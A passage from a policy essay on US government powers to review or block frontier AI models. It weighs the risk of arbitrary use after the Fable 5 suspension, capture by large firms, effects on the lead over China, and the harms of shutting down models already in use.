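Good evidence supports the fear that officials will use a blocking power arbitrarily. After the Fable 5 suspension, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and Hegseth cited the episode as vindication of his decision to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, as Lawfare noted. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether officials were attacking Anthropic or were just extreme about national security,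 according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Collin Burns was director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for four days, and the Washington Post reported that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

The executive order could cause the same problem. It lets officials help choose which companies get early access to a model but gives no criteria for the choice, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

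The usual reply is that the arbitrariness comes from the lack of a proper law. Lawfare's article argues that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set the framework. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge. The government would still need to act fast in some cases. The export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. A statute could allow that too, provided the order expired after, say, two weeks unless the government proved its case. Fable 5 was offline for longer than that, and the government never published its evidence.

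Large companies may also capture the system. On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI was acting from both real concern and self-interest, because a compulsory review favours rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A high threshold for review would reduce the burden on smaller companies. SB 53's revenue test already spares small developers its main duties, and a review could do the same. Companies' influence over the rules may be the greater danger. CyberScoop notes that the order gives AI companies a large say in which models the government tests, so making the system voluntary does not prevent capture.

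The objection that government review would erode the lead over China depends on how long the government holds a model. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and a 30-day review is about a seventh of that. The delays do not add up across releases, because a developer can continue training its next model while officials test the current one. Because work inside the company continues during the review, a review before release does little to restrain research agents used there. A rule strict enough to restrain them would reduce the lead more.

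Blocking a model that people already use causes different problems. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* reports that security specialists warned that restricting Fable 5 weakened American defenders and did little to constrain adversaries. The restriction also helped foreign competitors. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers abroad to use open-weight models. If customers move to open models, the government can no longer withdraw the models they use. This is a strong argument against sudden shutdowns and for testing models before launch, when no hospital or bank depends on them yet.
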